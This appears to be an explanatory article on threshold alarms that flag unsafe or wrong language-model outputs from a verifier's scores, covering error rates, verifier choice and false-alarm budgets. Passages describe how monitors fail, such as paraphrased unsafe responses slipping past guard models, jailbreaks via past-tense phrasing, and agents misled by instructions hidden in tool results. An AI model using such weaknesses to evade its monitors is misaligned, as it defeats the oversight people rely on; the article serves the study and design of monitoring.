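# Threshold alarms on a verifier's score for unsafe language model outputs

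## How a threshold on a verifier's score becomes an alarm

A threshold alarm is a simple safety device for a large language model. While the model produces its output, a second model, the verifier, scores how likely that output is to be safe or correct. If the score drops below a fixed threshold, an alarm goes off, and the operator can stop the output or have it checked.

Researchers disagree about how well a simple threshold works. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found that it is competitive with monitors that use more complex statistics, and that it flags the failures it catches sooner than they do. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) found that simple thresholds tended either to exceed the permitted rate of false alarms or to catch fewer failures than their proposed statistical test.

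### Why operators watch outputs in use

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and test them before release, but both steps leave gaps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks and safeguards, protections added in training may fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as a prompt in a language that was rare in the training data. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. People also use these models for so many purposes that no set of tests can cover every failure.

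Companies' own tests show that models still fail on some harmful requests. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1, then one of its newest models, on a large set of harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them through the programming interface with no standing instructions, and to 99.53% on the consumer site, where such instructions come before every conversation. That is roughly 53 and 5 failures per thousand requests. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and it graded strictly, so many of the failures were responses that discouraged the harmful act but still gave procedural detail. These figures do not measure how often the model does harm in ordinary use, since ordinary users mostly ask for other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about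 its own hard test sets. OpenAI regards model training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, but it monitors all external use in which the model operates tools.

Ideally, a group of experts would judge each output, but a chat application with millions of users needs decisions too quickly for that. Even with enough reviewers, the monitor would have to act before the output is finished, whereas Schirmer and colleagues define the label "safe" or "unsafe" only for the finished output. In their experiment on mathematics problems, another model produced the labels by comparing each final answer with the known solution, which a user asking a real question doesn't have. The monitor must therefore rely on an approximate signal.

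### The parts and the rule

The *generator* is the language model being monitored. Given a prompt, it produces an output as a sequence of *steps* $o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_T$, where the length $T$ varies between outputs. Depending on the use, a step may be a token (a word or part of a word), one stage of a mathematical solution, one reply in a chat, or one action of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools).

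After each step, a separate model, the *verifier*, takes the prompt and everything the generator has produced so far and returns a *score* $s_t$, usually between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean the output looks safer. The verifier may be a classifier for harmful text or a model trained to grade the steps of a calculation. Scores can fall and then recover because each one covers the whole output so far, not only the newest piece.

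The *threshold*, written $\lambda$, is a fixed number. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score is below it. In symbols, the state of the alarm after step $t$ is

$$\Phi_t = \mathbf{1}\{\text{there is a step } k \le t \text{ with } s_k < \lambda\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. A score exactly equal to $\lambda$ raises no alarm. Once the alarm is on it stays on, whatever the later scores are. The same $\lambda$ applies at every step, so a score after one line of a solution and a score after twenty lines face the same test. Schirmer and colleagues count this as a limitation, because a verifier's scores may depend systematically on how far the output has got.

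The rule has a second form that is often easier to work with. If any score up to step $t$ is below $\lambda$, then the lowest of those scores is below $\lambda$ as well. Conversely, if the lowest score is below $\lambda$, then that score is itself enough to set off the alarm. Hence

$$\Phi_t = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \min(s_1, \ldots, s_t) < \lambda.$$

The lowest score anywhere in a complete output is enough to determine whether the monitor raised an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues use the same equivalence, but their quantity increases with suspicion, so they compare its maximum with the threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study of alarms for AI agents, also uses the highest suspicion score, but takes it across several attempts at one task.

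The lowest recorded score for each output is enough to count the alarms at any threshold without running the models again. Finding when the alarms occur requires the full sequence of scores. Because the rule depends only on the minimum, one stray low score is enough to flag a safe output, however good the other scores are. Each further step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so longer outputs have more opportunities to set off the alarm.

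### Counting the errors

Researchers measure a monitor by running it on outputs whose true labels they know. Let $S$ be the set of safe outputs, $U$ the set of unsafe ones, and $A$ the set on which the monitor raised an alarm at any step. Vertical bars denote the number of outputs in a set.

The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

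*Power* is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and the *missed detection rate* is the share of unsafe outputs that it lets pass:

$$\text{power} = \frac{|A \cap U|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{missed detection rate} = 1 - \text{power}.$$

The false alarm rate on a test set estimates the probability that a safe output's lowest score is below $\lambda$. Power estimates the corresponding probability for an unsafe output.

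*Detection delay* concerns timing. For each unsafe output that the monitor catches, Schirmer and colleagues divide the step of the alarm, $\tau_i$, by the total number of steps, $T_i$. They then take the average:

$$\text{detection delay} = \frac{1}{|A \cap U|} \sum_{i \in A \cap U} \frac{\tau_i}{T_i}.$$

A delay of 0.5 means the alarm comes halfway through on average, and a delay of 1 means it comes at the last step, when the generator has already finished.

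Since each output has a single label, the delay runs from the start of the output, not from the first harmful or mistaken passage. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth line and the alarm comes at the second, the alarm counts as a correct and early detection, even though nothing was wrong yet. An alarm at a dubious passage counts as false if the output ends up with a safe label.

### A worked example

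Take four invented outputs, each four steps long. Two are safe and two are unsafe.

| Output | True label | Scores at steps 1 to 4 | Lowest score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70 | no alarm | no alarm |
| B | safe | 0.80, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.45 | no alarm | alarm at step 2 (false) |
| C | unsafe | 0.90, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20 | alarm at step 2 | alarm at step 2 |
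| D | unsafe | 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.55 | no alarm (missed) | alarm at step 4 |

The error measures follow by counting.

| Measure | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0 of 2 = 0% | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| Power | 1 of 2 = 50% | 2 of 2 = 100% |
| Missed detection rate | 1 of 2 = 50% | 0 of 2 = 0% |
| Detection delay | 2/4 = 0.50 | average of 2/4 and 4/4 = 0.75 |

The monitor makes one error at a threshold of 0.40, where it misses D, and one at 0.60, where it flags B, whose score dipped once and then recovered to 0.90. At 0.50 it makes both errors. No threshold handles all four outputs correctly, because catching D requires a threshold above 0.55 and not flagging B requires one no higher than 0.45. The safe output, B, has a lower minimum score than the unsafe output, D, and only a different verifier, or a rule that uses more than the minimum, could rank them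 correctly.

At the higher threshold the monitor raises three alarms, and one of them is false. A third of the alarms are therefore false, but the false alarm rate is a half, because it is the fraction of safe outputs that raise an alarm. The two quantities can differ much more when unsafe outputs are rare.

### What happens as the threshold rises

Raising the threshold can only add outputs to the set whose lowest score is below it. The false alarm rate and power therefore rise or stay the same, while the missed detection rate falls or stays the same. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0 never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that such a rule has a false alarm rate of zero but is useless. A threshold above 1 flags every output at its first step, which gives full power and a false alarm rate of 100%.

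Their experiments show the same movement. On HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers, they applied the rule to one verifier's scores with two different thresholds. They took the first directly from the false alarm rate they were willing to accept (40%) and set the second from labelled examples. "Unsafe" here means that the agent's final answer was wrong. The first monitor flagged 84% of the failed attempts, but also 60% of the successful ones. The second flagged only 36% of the failed attempts and 12% of the successful ones. If the verifier and the rule stay fixed, changing the threshold can only trade missed failures against false alarms.

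Raising the threshold can either shorten or lengthen the average detection delay. For any single output, a higher threshold makes the alarm come earlier or leaves it where it was. But the average includes only the outputs that the monitor catches, so it can rise when the higher threshold catches more of them. In the worked example, it rises from 0.50 to 0.75 because the higher threshold also catches D, whose alarm comes at the last step. Similarly, a monitor that catches a few blatant failures very early can have a shorter average delay than one that catches the same failures just as early and also catches some subtle ones, so the delay is informative only when considered together with the power.

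### Verifier, monitor and action

A verifier gives its judgement as a score, and a monitor turns scores into a decision about whether to raise an alarm. In Gao's account, an operator deploys a score, a way of combining scores and a threshold, and a measure of how well the score ranks examples is not enough to predict how the whole system will behave. The two HotpotQA monitors used the same verifier, yet one raised false alarms five times as often as the other. A false alarm rate is therefore a property of the whole monitor on a given kind of output.

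An alarm is also separate from the action that follows it. Schirmer and colleagues mention halting the generator, passing the output to a stronger verifier and calling in a human reviewer. Their rule and its error rates are the same in each case, but the consequences of an error differ. For example, Anthropic's protection against harmful cyber use of Claude Fable 5.1 has two stages. A probe, which is a lightweight detector that works on the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. The verdicts of the probe and a separate language model then determine whether the conversation is blocked. If only the probe raises a false alarm, the result is a second check that the user may never notice. If the false alarm survives both stages, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request on most interfaces.

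If the generator stops at the alarm, nobody can establish whether the complete output would have been safe. Counting errors as in the worked example therefore requires recording alarms without acting on them, so that every output runs to its end.

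## Choosing the verifier and its score

A threshold alarm can use any score that tends to be lower for unsafe outputs than for safe ones. The score can come from a model trained to check reasoning, a classifier for harmful text, a general-purpose model asked to grade outputs, or the generator itself. These scores differ greatly in how well they separate safe outputs from unsafe ones, and no threshold can make up for poor separation.

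Many of these models report the probability that a text is unsafe. One minus that probability gives a score on which high means safe.

### Process reward models

A process reward model grades a solution step by step. For their mathematics experiments, Schirmer and colleagues used the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They built it by taking a language model with 7 billion parameters and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small part that outputs a single number. At the last token of each step, this number estimates the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it.

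The number behaves like a probability because of the way they trained the model. For a step with label $y$ (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and score $s$, the training penalty is

$$-\left[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right].$$

If a fraction $q$ of similar steps are correct, the average penalty for giving them a score $s$ is $-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$, which is lowest at $s=q$. Training therefore pushes the score towards $q$, but only for steps like those in the training data.

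Zhang and colleagues used two methods to produce the labels. They had models complete each solution eight times from a given step, and marked the step as wrong if none of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A larger language model then checked the reasoning directly, and they kept only the solutions on which both methods agreed about where the error was. The second check matters because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one, so completions measure the chance of reaching the right answer later, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct.

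This difference affects a threshold alarm, which depends on the lowest score in the output. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of reducing a solution's step scores to one number to pick the best of eight solutions. The lowest score worked well for verifiers trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge, but the last step's score worked better for verifiers trained only on completions. In four older process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so an alarm built on such a model would often sound only after the answer had been written. This evidence is indirect because picking the best solution is a different task from raising alarms, but it favours a verifier trained to judge the steps themselves.

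Even a verifier that judges steps well can conflict with a label based on the final answer, because some solutions reach the right answer through a faulty step. The 7-billion-parameter model found the faulty step in 68% of 94 such solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Schirmer and colleagues label solutions by their final answers, so they would count an alarm on any of these 94 solutions as false.

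### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier, or guard model, is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe according to a list of forbidden kinds of content. Later guard models followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. The model reads a conversation together with an instruction to classify it, and gives its verdict as the next token. Like any language model, it computes a probability for every possible next token, so an operator can use the probability of the token "safe" as the score. In their experiment on harmful conversations, Schirmer and colleagues gave Llama Guard the conversation up to the current turn and recorded this probability, repeating the process for each turn.

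Its successors include Llama Guard 3 and 4, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. According to the survey of the field in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), some of the newest, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral, accept a policy written by the operator. The operator can then change the definition of "unsafe" without training a new model. Except for a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, these models all classify completed responses, whereas a monitor has to score unfinished ones.

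### Classifiers trained on partial text

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured the effect of training a verifier on whole responses and then running it on partial ones. Their model, which had 7 billion parameters, flagged 7% of benign responses and 92% of harmful ones when it was given whole responses. When they ran it after every token, it flagged 37% of the benign responses and 98% of the harmful ones.

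Part of that rise comes from scoring more often, since each score gives a safe response another chance to fall below the threshold. But frequent scoring doesn't have to produce so many false alarms. Li and colleagues' own Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) also scores every token, and at the same size it flagged 97% of harmful responses and only 2% of benign ones. In both token-by-token tests, the alarm waited for a set number of suspicious tokens, between one and ten, and Li and colleagues chose that number using separate data.

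SCM learned from labels on individual words. A language model labelled each sentence in the training responses, and Li and colleagues then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. During training, SCM also scored each response as a whole, and it was penalised if it rated a response as harmful but none of its tokens as harmful. Its token scores therefore came to reflect the whole response.

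In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead score the text at the end of each sentence. They argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgement, while waiting for the whole response is too slow. They trained their model on 62,000 full and partial conversations, and sampled the unsafe ones most densely around the sentence where harm first appears. The table gives their results on WildGuardTest, a public set of responses to ordinary and adversarial prompts.

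| Verifier | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen (trained on whole responses) | 71.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 63.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream (scores every token) | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (general-purpose) | 39.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (general-purpose) | 29.4% | 6.5% |

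The verifiers have different false alarm rates here, so the first column alone doesn't rank them fairly. SentGuard caught more failures early and raised fewer false alarms than every other verifier except the token-level version of Qwen3Guard, which raised slightly fewer false alarms but caught far fewer failures early. Its false alarm rate is some evidence against the claim that scoring every token must lead to frequent false alarms. SentGuard's lead was smaller on other test sets, and on one of them, Safe-RLHF, it flagged 15% of safe responses.

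An early alarm can also come from a verifier that reacts to the user's request and hardly at all to the response. Lenin and colleagues found this fault in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, a small model that gives a probability of harm after every token. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its original training data, 98% were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well in training by looking only at the prompt. They tested it on pairs with the same prompt, where one response was safe and the other unsafe. The model handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it on 106,043 further responses, in which about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly, and averaged the new model with the old one. False positives fell by 38%, and the average F1 score on six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6. (F1 is a 0-to-100 measure that is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe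 texts and most of its flags are right.)

Other guard models have the same weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. A monitor with this fault would raise alarms on many proper refusals of harmful requests.

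### General models that write a probability

An operator can also ask a general-purpose model to check an output and give its confidence as a number. This needs no training and works for any kind of error the operator can describe. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve such models, all older than today's strongest, on spotting invented or incorrect citations. Given the same prompt, the models flagged between 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 70% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the valid citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than most, catching 92% of the bad citations while flagging 16% of the valid ones.

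These models judged complete citations. In Yu and colleagues' table, the two general models were the slowest to detect harm in unfinished responses. Neither had been trained for that task, so the comparison measures what an operator gets without further work, not the best such models could do.

### Signals from the generator itself

The generator computes a probability for every token as it writes, so a score based on these probabilities costs almost nothing. Schirmer and colleagues tested whether it could replace an external verifier. They took step-by-step solutions to MATH problems by Mistral-7B-Instruct, and scored each step $k$ by its least likely token:

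$$s_k=\min_{j\,\in\,\text{step }k}\ \log p(w_j \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\ldots,w_{j-1}).$$

$w_j$ is the $j$-th token of the solution, and $p$ is the probability the generator assigned to it. The logarithm is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls as the token becomes less likely, so a single improbable token gives the whole step a low score.

With a false alarm budget near 30%, monitors using the process reward model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors using the token probabilities caught about 50%. Schirmer and colleagues found this gap with all four alarm methods they compared. Flagging 30% of outputs at random would catch 30% of the wrong ones, so the token probabilities are still somewhat useful, and they require no external verifier. Self-certainty, a measure based on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, did no better than the token probabilities.

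A likely reason is that a token's probability depends on wording as well as correctness, so a wrong step in routine language may contain no improbable token, and a correct step may include an unusual word. The experiment covered one kind of task and one generator, which solved only 26% of the problems, so the gap could be larger or smaller with other generators or tasks.

The generator can also write an estimate of its confidence in its own answer, but these estimates tend to be too high to be of much use. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, a 2026 study of such estimates, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 on 91% of the questions in one collection. A cut-off of 50 marked almost no answers as doubtful, while a cut-off of 100 marked most of the correct answers as doubtful.

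*Activation probes*, such as the one in Anthropic's protection against harmful cyber use, use the generator's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that turns these numbers into a score. The generator has already done most of the computation, so a probe adds very little. But a probe's weights fit the internal activity of one particular model, which makes probes hard to transfer to models with a different architecture, as Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbGuard*. An operator who can obtain only the generator's text can't use a probe either. ProbGuard itself feeds the generator's token probabilities to a separate model that forecasts whether the rest of the response will be unsafe.

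### How much training for the task helps

Schirmer and colleagues also monitored two collections of harmful text. The first was FineHarm, a set of single responses that Li and colleagues built to train and test SCM. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of SCM as verifier, the monitors had power close to 1. The second was Anthropic's Red Teaming data, in which people tried over several turns to draw harmful replies from a model. With Llama Guard as verifier, power stayed below 0.8 on this data, even with a large false alarm budget. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs a verifier suited to its use.

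The contrast supports that conclusion but does not isolate the effect of training, because both the verifier and the data changed. One dataset has single responses and the other has whole conversations, and their labels also differ. The Red Teaming labels record how successful each attack was, which need not match Llama Guard's list of forbidden content.

FineHarm was probably the easier test, too. Li and colleagues kept only responses whose sentence labels agreed with the label of the whole response, and the final set has about 29,000 of the initial 43,000 responses. This filter probably removed many borderline cases. The same process also labelled both SCM's training data and the test data. An operator with less tidy data should expect lower power than FineHarm suggests, even from a verifier trained for the task.

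### Ranking well and giving truthful probabilities

A score can be good in two ways. It *ranks* well if unsafe outputs nearly always score lower than safe ones. It is *well calibrated* if about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are safe, and likewise for every other score.

Neither property implies the other. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the MATH problems. A verifier that scored each of its solutions at 0.9 would give accurate probabilities, since 90% of them are correct, but it couldn't distinguish a right solution from a wrong one. A verifier that scored every correct solution at 0.99 and every wrong one at 0.98 would give far too high a probability to the wrong solutions, but a threshold of 0.985 would separate the two groups perfectly.

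A threshold alarm needs good ranking. To see why, let $g$ be any function that always increases, such as one that squeezes all scores towards 1. Then

$$s<\lambda \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(s)<g(\lambda).$$

If the operator moves the threshold along with the scores, the monitor raises the same alarms at the same steps. The rule works just as well with the token log-probabilities above, which are negative numbers rather than probabilities.

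The ranking has to hold when whole outputs are compared by their lowest scores. A verifier that reliably identifies the weakest step within each solution can still be a poor monitor if its scores are lower on all hard problems or all long responses. The distortion $g$ must also be the same for every output. If a verifier is overconfident about medical questions but not legal ones, the distortion changes the order of the outputs, and a single threshold can't correct that.

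Lek and colleagues' tests include a case of good ranking with poor probabilities. They ran ShieldGemma 2B on question-answer pairs from Safe-RLHF. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking across all thresholds, was 91 out of 100. The model's F1 score was just 26 when they counted a response as unsafe only if its probability of harm exceeded 0.5. The model ranked unsafe responses above safe ones but seems to have given few of the unsafe ones a probability over 0.5. An operator who kept the natural-looking cut-off of 0.5 would reject a useful verifier, but setting the threshold from labelled examples could recover much of its value.

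Calibrated probabilities help an operator without labelled examples pick a sensible starting threshold, and they make scores from different verifiers comparable. Calibration alone doesn't keep false alarms within a set limit, because the alarm depends on the lowest of many scores.

### Overlap between safe and unsafe outputs

The most serious fault is overlap, where many safe outputs score lower than many unsafe ones. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) has an example from translating mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can check. A model called FormalAlign gave each translation a certainty score, and the researchers flagged translations that scored at or below a threshold. Their counts for one of their data sets, which has 182 correct and 289 incorrect translations, give the following rates.

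| Threshold | Correct translations flagged (false alarms) | Incorrect translations flagged (power) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 96% |

None of the thresholds in the table works well. Flagging at random would give equal numbers in the two columns, and FormalAlign's scores do only a little better. At a threshold of 0.3, FormalAlign flagged three quarters of the correct translations, yet 32 of the 76 translations it let through were still wrong.

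Overlap also grows as the material gets harder. Zhang and colleagues tested their process reward model on solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. On MATH problems, it wrongly found an error in 10% of the fully correct solutions and located the first error in 68% of the faulty ones. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the figures were 17% and 55%.

### Coarse scores and ties

When a model writes its confidence as text, it tends to use a few round numbers. Many outputs then have the same score, and no threshold can separate them. Suppose 3% of safe outputs have a lowest score under 0.90 and another 15% have a lowest score of exactly 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 gives a false alarm rate of 3%, and any threshold slightly above it gives at least 18%. An operator who can accept a rate of up to 10% is therefore limited to 3%, and misses any additional unsafe outputs that a finer score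 would have caught.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their citation checkers. They recorded the confidence that eight models gave for each citation and looked for the best threshold. For seven models, the best threshold raised F1 by less than 0.35 points over the default of 0.5, because moving the threshold between two common values changed almost nothing. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 8 points, but only by raising its false alarm rate from 10% to 34%.

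The alarm rule must specify how to treat ties. Here, a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm, which reduces false alarms. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) instead flags ties, because its goal is a guaranteed rate of catching unsupported citations. If the provider exposes token probabilities, an operator can avoid most ties by using the probability of the verdict token as the score instead of a written number.

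### Overconfidence and sensitivity to wording

Lek and colleagues compared the probabilities given by 13 guard models with the true labels on seven data sets. They grouped the predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, called the expected calibration error. It averaged 9 percentage points for the best model, their own LLaDA-Guard, and 26 for the worst. The error also varied between data sets for the same model. For Llama Guard 3, it was 2 points on one set of responses and 27 on another. A score of 0.8 can therefore correspond to quite different probabilities that an output is unsafe, depending on the material.

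If overconfidence shifts all scores in the same way, a suitable threshold corrects for it. Confident mistakes are harder to correct because they are failures of ranking as well as calibration. An unsafe output with a score of 0.99 ranks among the safest outputs, so the monitor can catch it only by flagging nearly everything.

Rewording an output can change its score even when the meaning stays the same. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41. Any threshold between the two scores would raise an alarm only on the second.

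Pinneri and Louizos then had a language model rephrase a large number of responses and scored the results with six guard models. They counted how often at least one paraphrase fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the original. This happened in under 1% of cases for every model when the original scored 0.75 or more, but in 36% to 75% of cases when it scored 0.25 or less. On these figures, ordinary rewording rarely turns a clearly safe response into a false alarm, but an unsafe response often has at least one paraphrase that the alarm would miss.

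The second result is less certain than the first. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the original meaning, so some paraphrases may actually have been safer than the originals. The round percentages for several models also suggest that few responses fell in the low-scoring group. The first result depends on the responses being written in an ordinary style. When Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten as legalese, Shakespearean English or pirate talk, the rate for clearly safe responses rose to 6% for Llama Guard 3 and 19% for Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model.

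Training the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response a similar score reduced the problem. Averaged over the three groups of scores, the share of responses with a changed verdict fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard 3, and the model's accuracy on a standard test rose slightly. But for clearly safe responses in the unusual styles, the share rose to 10% for Llama Guard 3 and 27% for Granite Guardian.

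The wording of the instructions also matters for a general-purpose verifier. Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt on four models. Each model's false alarm rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points across the prompts, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. An operator should therefore finalize the verifier's prompt before setting the threshold, and treat the verifier as a new one after any later edit to the prompt.

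### Selecting a verifier

First, the verifier's training must match the harm the alarm is meant to catch. A process reward model suits mathematical reasoning but isn't trained to recognise abuse, and a safeguard classifier has a list of forbidden content that may differ from the operator's. If the operator's rules are unusual, a guard model that accepts a written policy is a natural candidate. Published test scores are a weak guide, since Llama Guard 3's calibration error varied tenfold between data sets. A small labelled sample from the operator's application is more informative, particularly if it includes safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt and several paraphrases of each. Comparing their scores shows whether the verifier is scoring the prompt or the phrasing instead of the content.

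Granularity is how much text the verifier reads between scores, and it should match how the verifier was trained. When Li and colleagues ran a classifier trained on whole responses after every token, it flagged 37% of benign responses. For chat, sentence-level and token-level verifiers can both work. Published results don't settle which is better, because the models compared also differ in size and training data. Reasoning is easier to divide, because a process reward model needs a complete step before it can judge whether the step is correct.

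The computation needed at each step depends on how the verifier reads the text. Some classifiers reread the response from the beginning each time they score it. For a response of 1,000 tokens, scoring after every token then means reading $1+2+\cdots+1000$, or about 500,000 tokens, not counting the prompt. Scoring after every 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, reduces this to 25,500. A verifier designed for streaming keeps its earlier computation and reads each token once. HaloGuard 2.0, with 0.8 billion parameters, takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when it monitors 64 responses at once on one H100, a data-centre chip. The general-purpose models in Kim and colleagues' tests mostly took between 1 and 10 seconds per citation, which is too slow to check every sentence of a live chat but may be acceptable before an agent takes an important action.

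A larger verifier can still be worth the extra computation. In the experiment with Mistral-7B, monitoring required running a process reward model about as large as the generator, but this verifier raised power from about 50% to more than 90% with the same limit on false alarms.

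## Choosing the unit, the false alarm budget and the labelled examples

Before setting a threshold, an operator has to decide what counts as one alarm, how many false alarms are tolerable and which labelled examples will represent real traffic. The *unit* is what the operator counts alarms on, such as a response, a conversation or an agent's task.

### A rate per step is not a rate per response

Suppose the score falls below the threshold at 5% of the steps in safe responses. A response with ten steps then has ten chances to set off a false alarm, and one is enough. Let $p$ be the chance at each step and $n$ the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is $(1-p)^n$, so

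$$\text{false alarm rate per response} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Steps in one response are rarely independent, because each score covers all the text so far. Gao gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence:

$$p \;\le\; \text{false alarm rate per response} \;\le\; \min(1,\,np).$$

The rate equals $p$ if the same responses raise an alarm at every step, and reaches $np$ if no response raises more than one alarm. For $p=5\%$, the possible rates are as follows.

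| Steps per response | Lowest possible rate | Rate if steps are independent | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

An operator who knows only the false alarm rate per step could use the upper limit to set a budget of 0.5% per step, which keeps the rate for ten-step responses to at most 5%. That may be far stricter than necessary. A better method is to take the lowest score in each safe response and count how many of these scores fall below the threshold, because this count already reflects any dependence between steps. Schirmer et al. and Sadhuka et al. both define the false alarm rate over the whole output for this reason.

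False alarms also compound across responses. With a false alarm rate of 1% per response, someone who receives 100 safe responses has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent. The unit should therefore be whatever an alarm disrupts or a reviewer has to read. This is the response if an alarm blocks one reply, the conversation if a reviewer reads the whole chat, and usually the task if an alarm halts an agent.

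A system that retries failed tasks needs an even larger unit. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents meet malicious instructions hidden in the results of their tools. With one attempt per unit and a 5% false alarm budget, a monitor that read only the visible history caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases. With ten attempts per unit and a new threshold for the same budget, it caught 2 of 38. These numbers are small, but the lower catch rate makes sense because ten attempts give safe behaviour more chances to raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter to stay within the budget.

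### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

The false alarm rate is the share of safe units that trigger an alarm, so an operator can't work out from it alone what share of alarms will be correct. If a service produces 1,000,000 responses a day and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, it produces 100 unsafe responses and 999,900 safe ones. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% and power of 90% then raises about 9,999 false alarms and 90 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

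In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of units is unsafe, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\times \text{false alarm rate}}.$$

Raising the power to 100% would barely change the result, since it would add only ten true alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate has much more effect. With the power unchanged, about 8% of alarms are correct at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and nearly half are at 0.01%.

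Published tests usually contain far more failures than this. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that depart from their instructions, 8.1% of cases are unsafe. One monitor, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4% of the unsafe cases and flagged 5.6% of the safe ones, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. Another, which matched fixed patterns, caught 86% of the unsafe cases but flagged 78% of the safe ones, so only 9% of its alarms were correct. If 1 case in 10,000 were unsafe, only about 1 in 590 alarms from even the better monitor would be correct.

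Even moderately rare failures are hard to detect without too many false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict from an unfinished sequence of actions whether an agent was heading for something unethical. It set two requirements: a missed detection rate of at most 25%, and at least 70% of alarms correct when 8% of cases are unethical. By the formula above, a monitor that misses 25% of unethical cases needs a false alarm rate below 2.8% to meet the second requirement. None of the models met both.

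The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the human side of those chats for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, about nine per million. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A low flagging rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the flagged transcripts contain clear misuse, and it doesn't show what the check missed.

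### Setting the budget from review capacity and the cost of a miss

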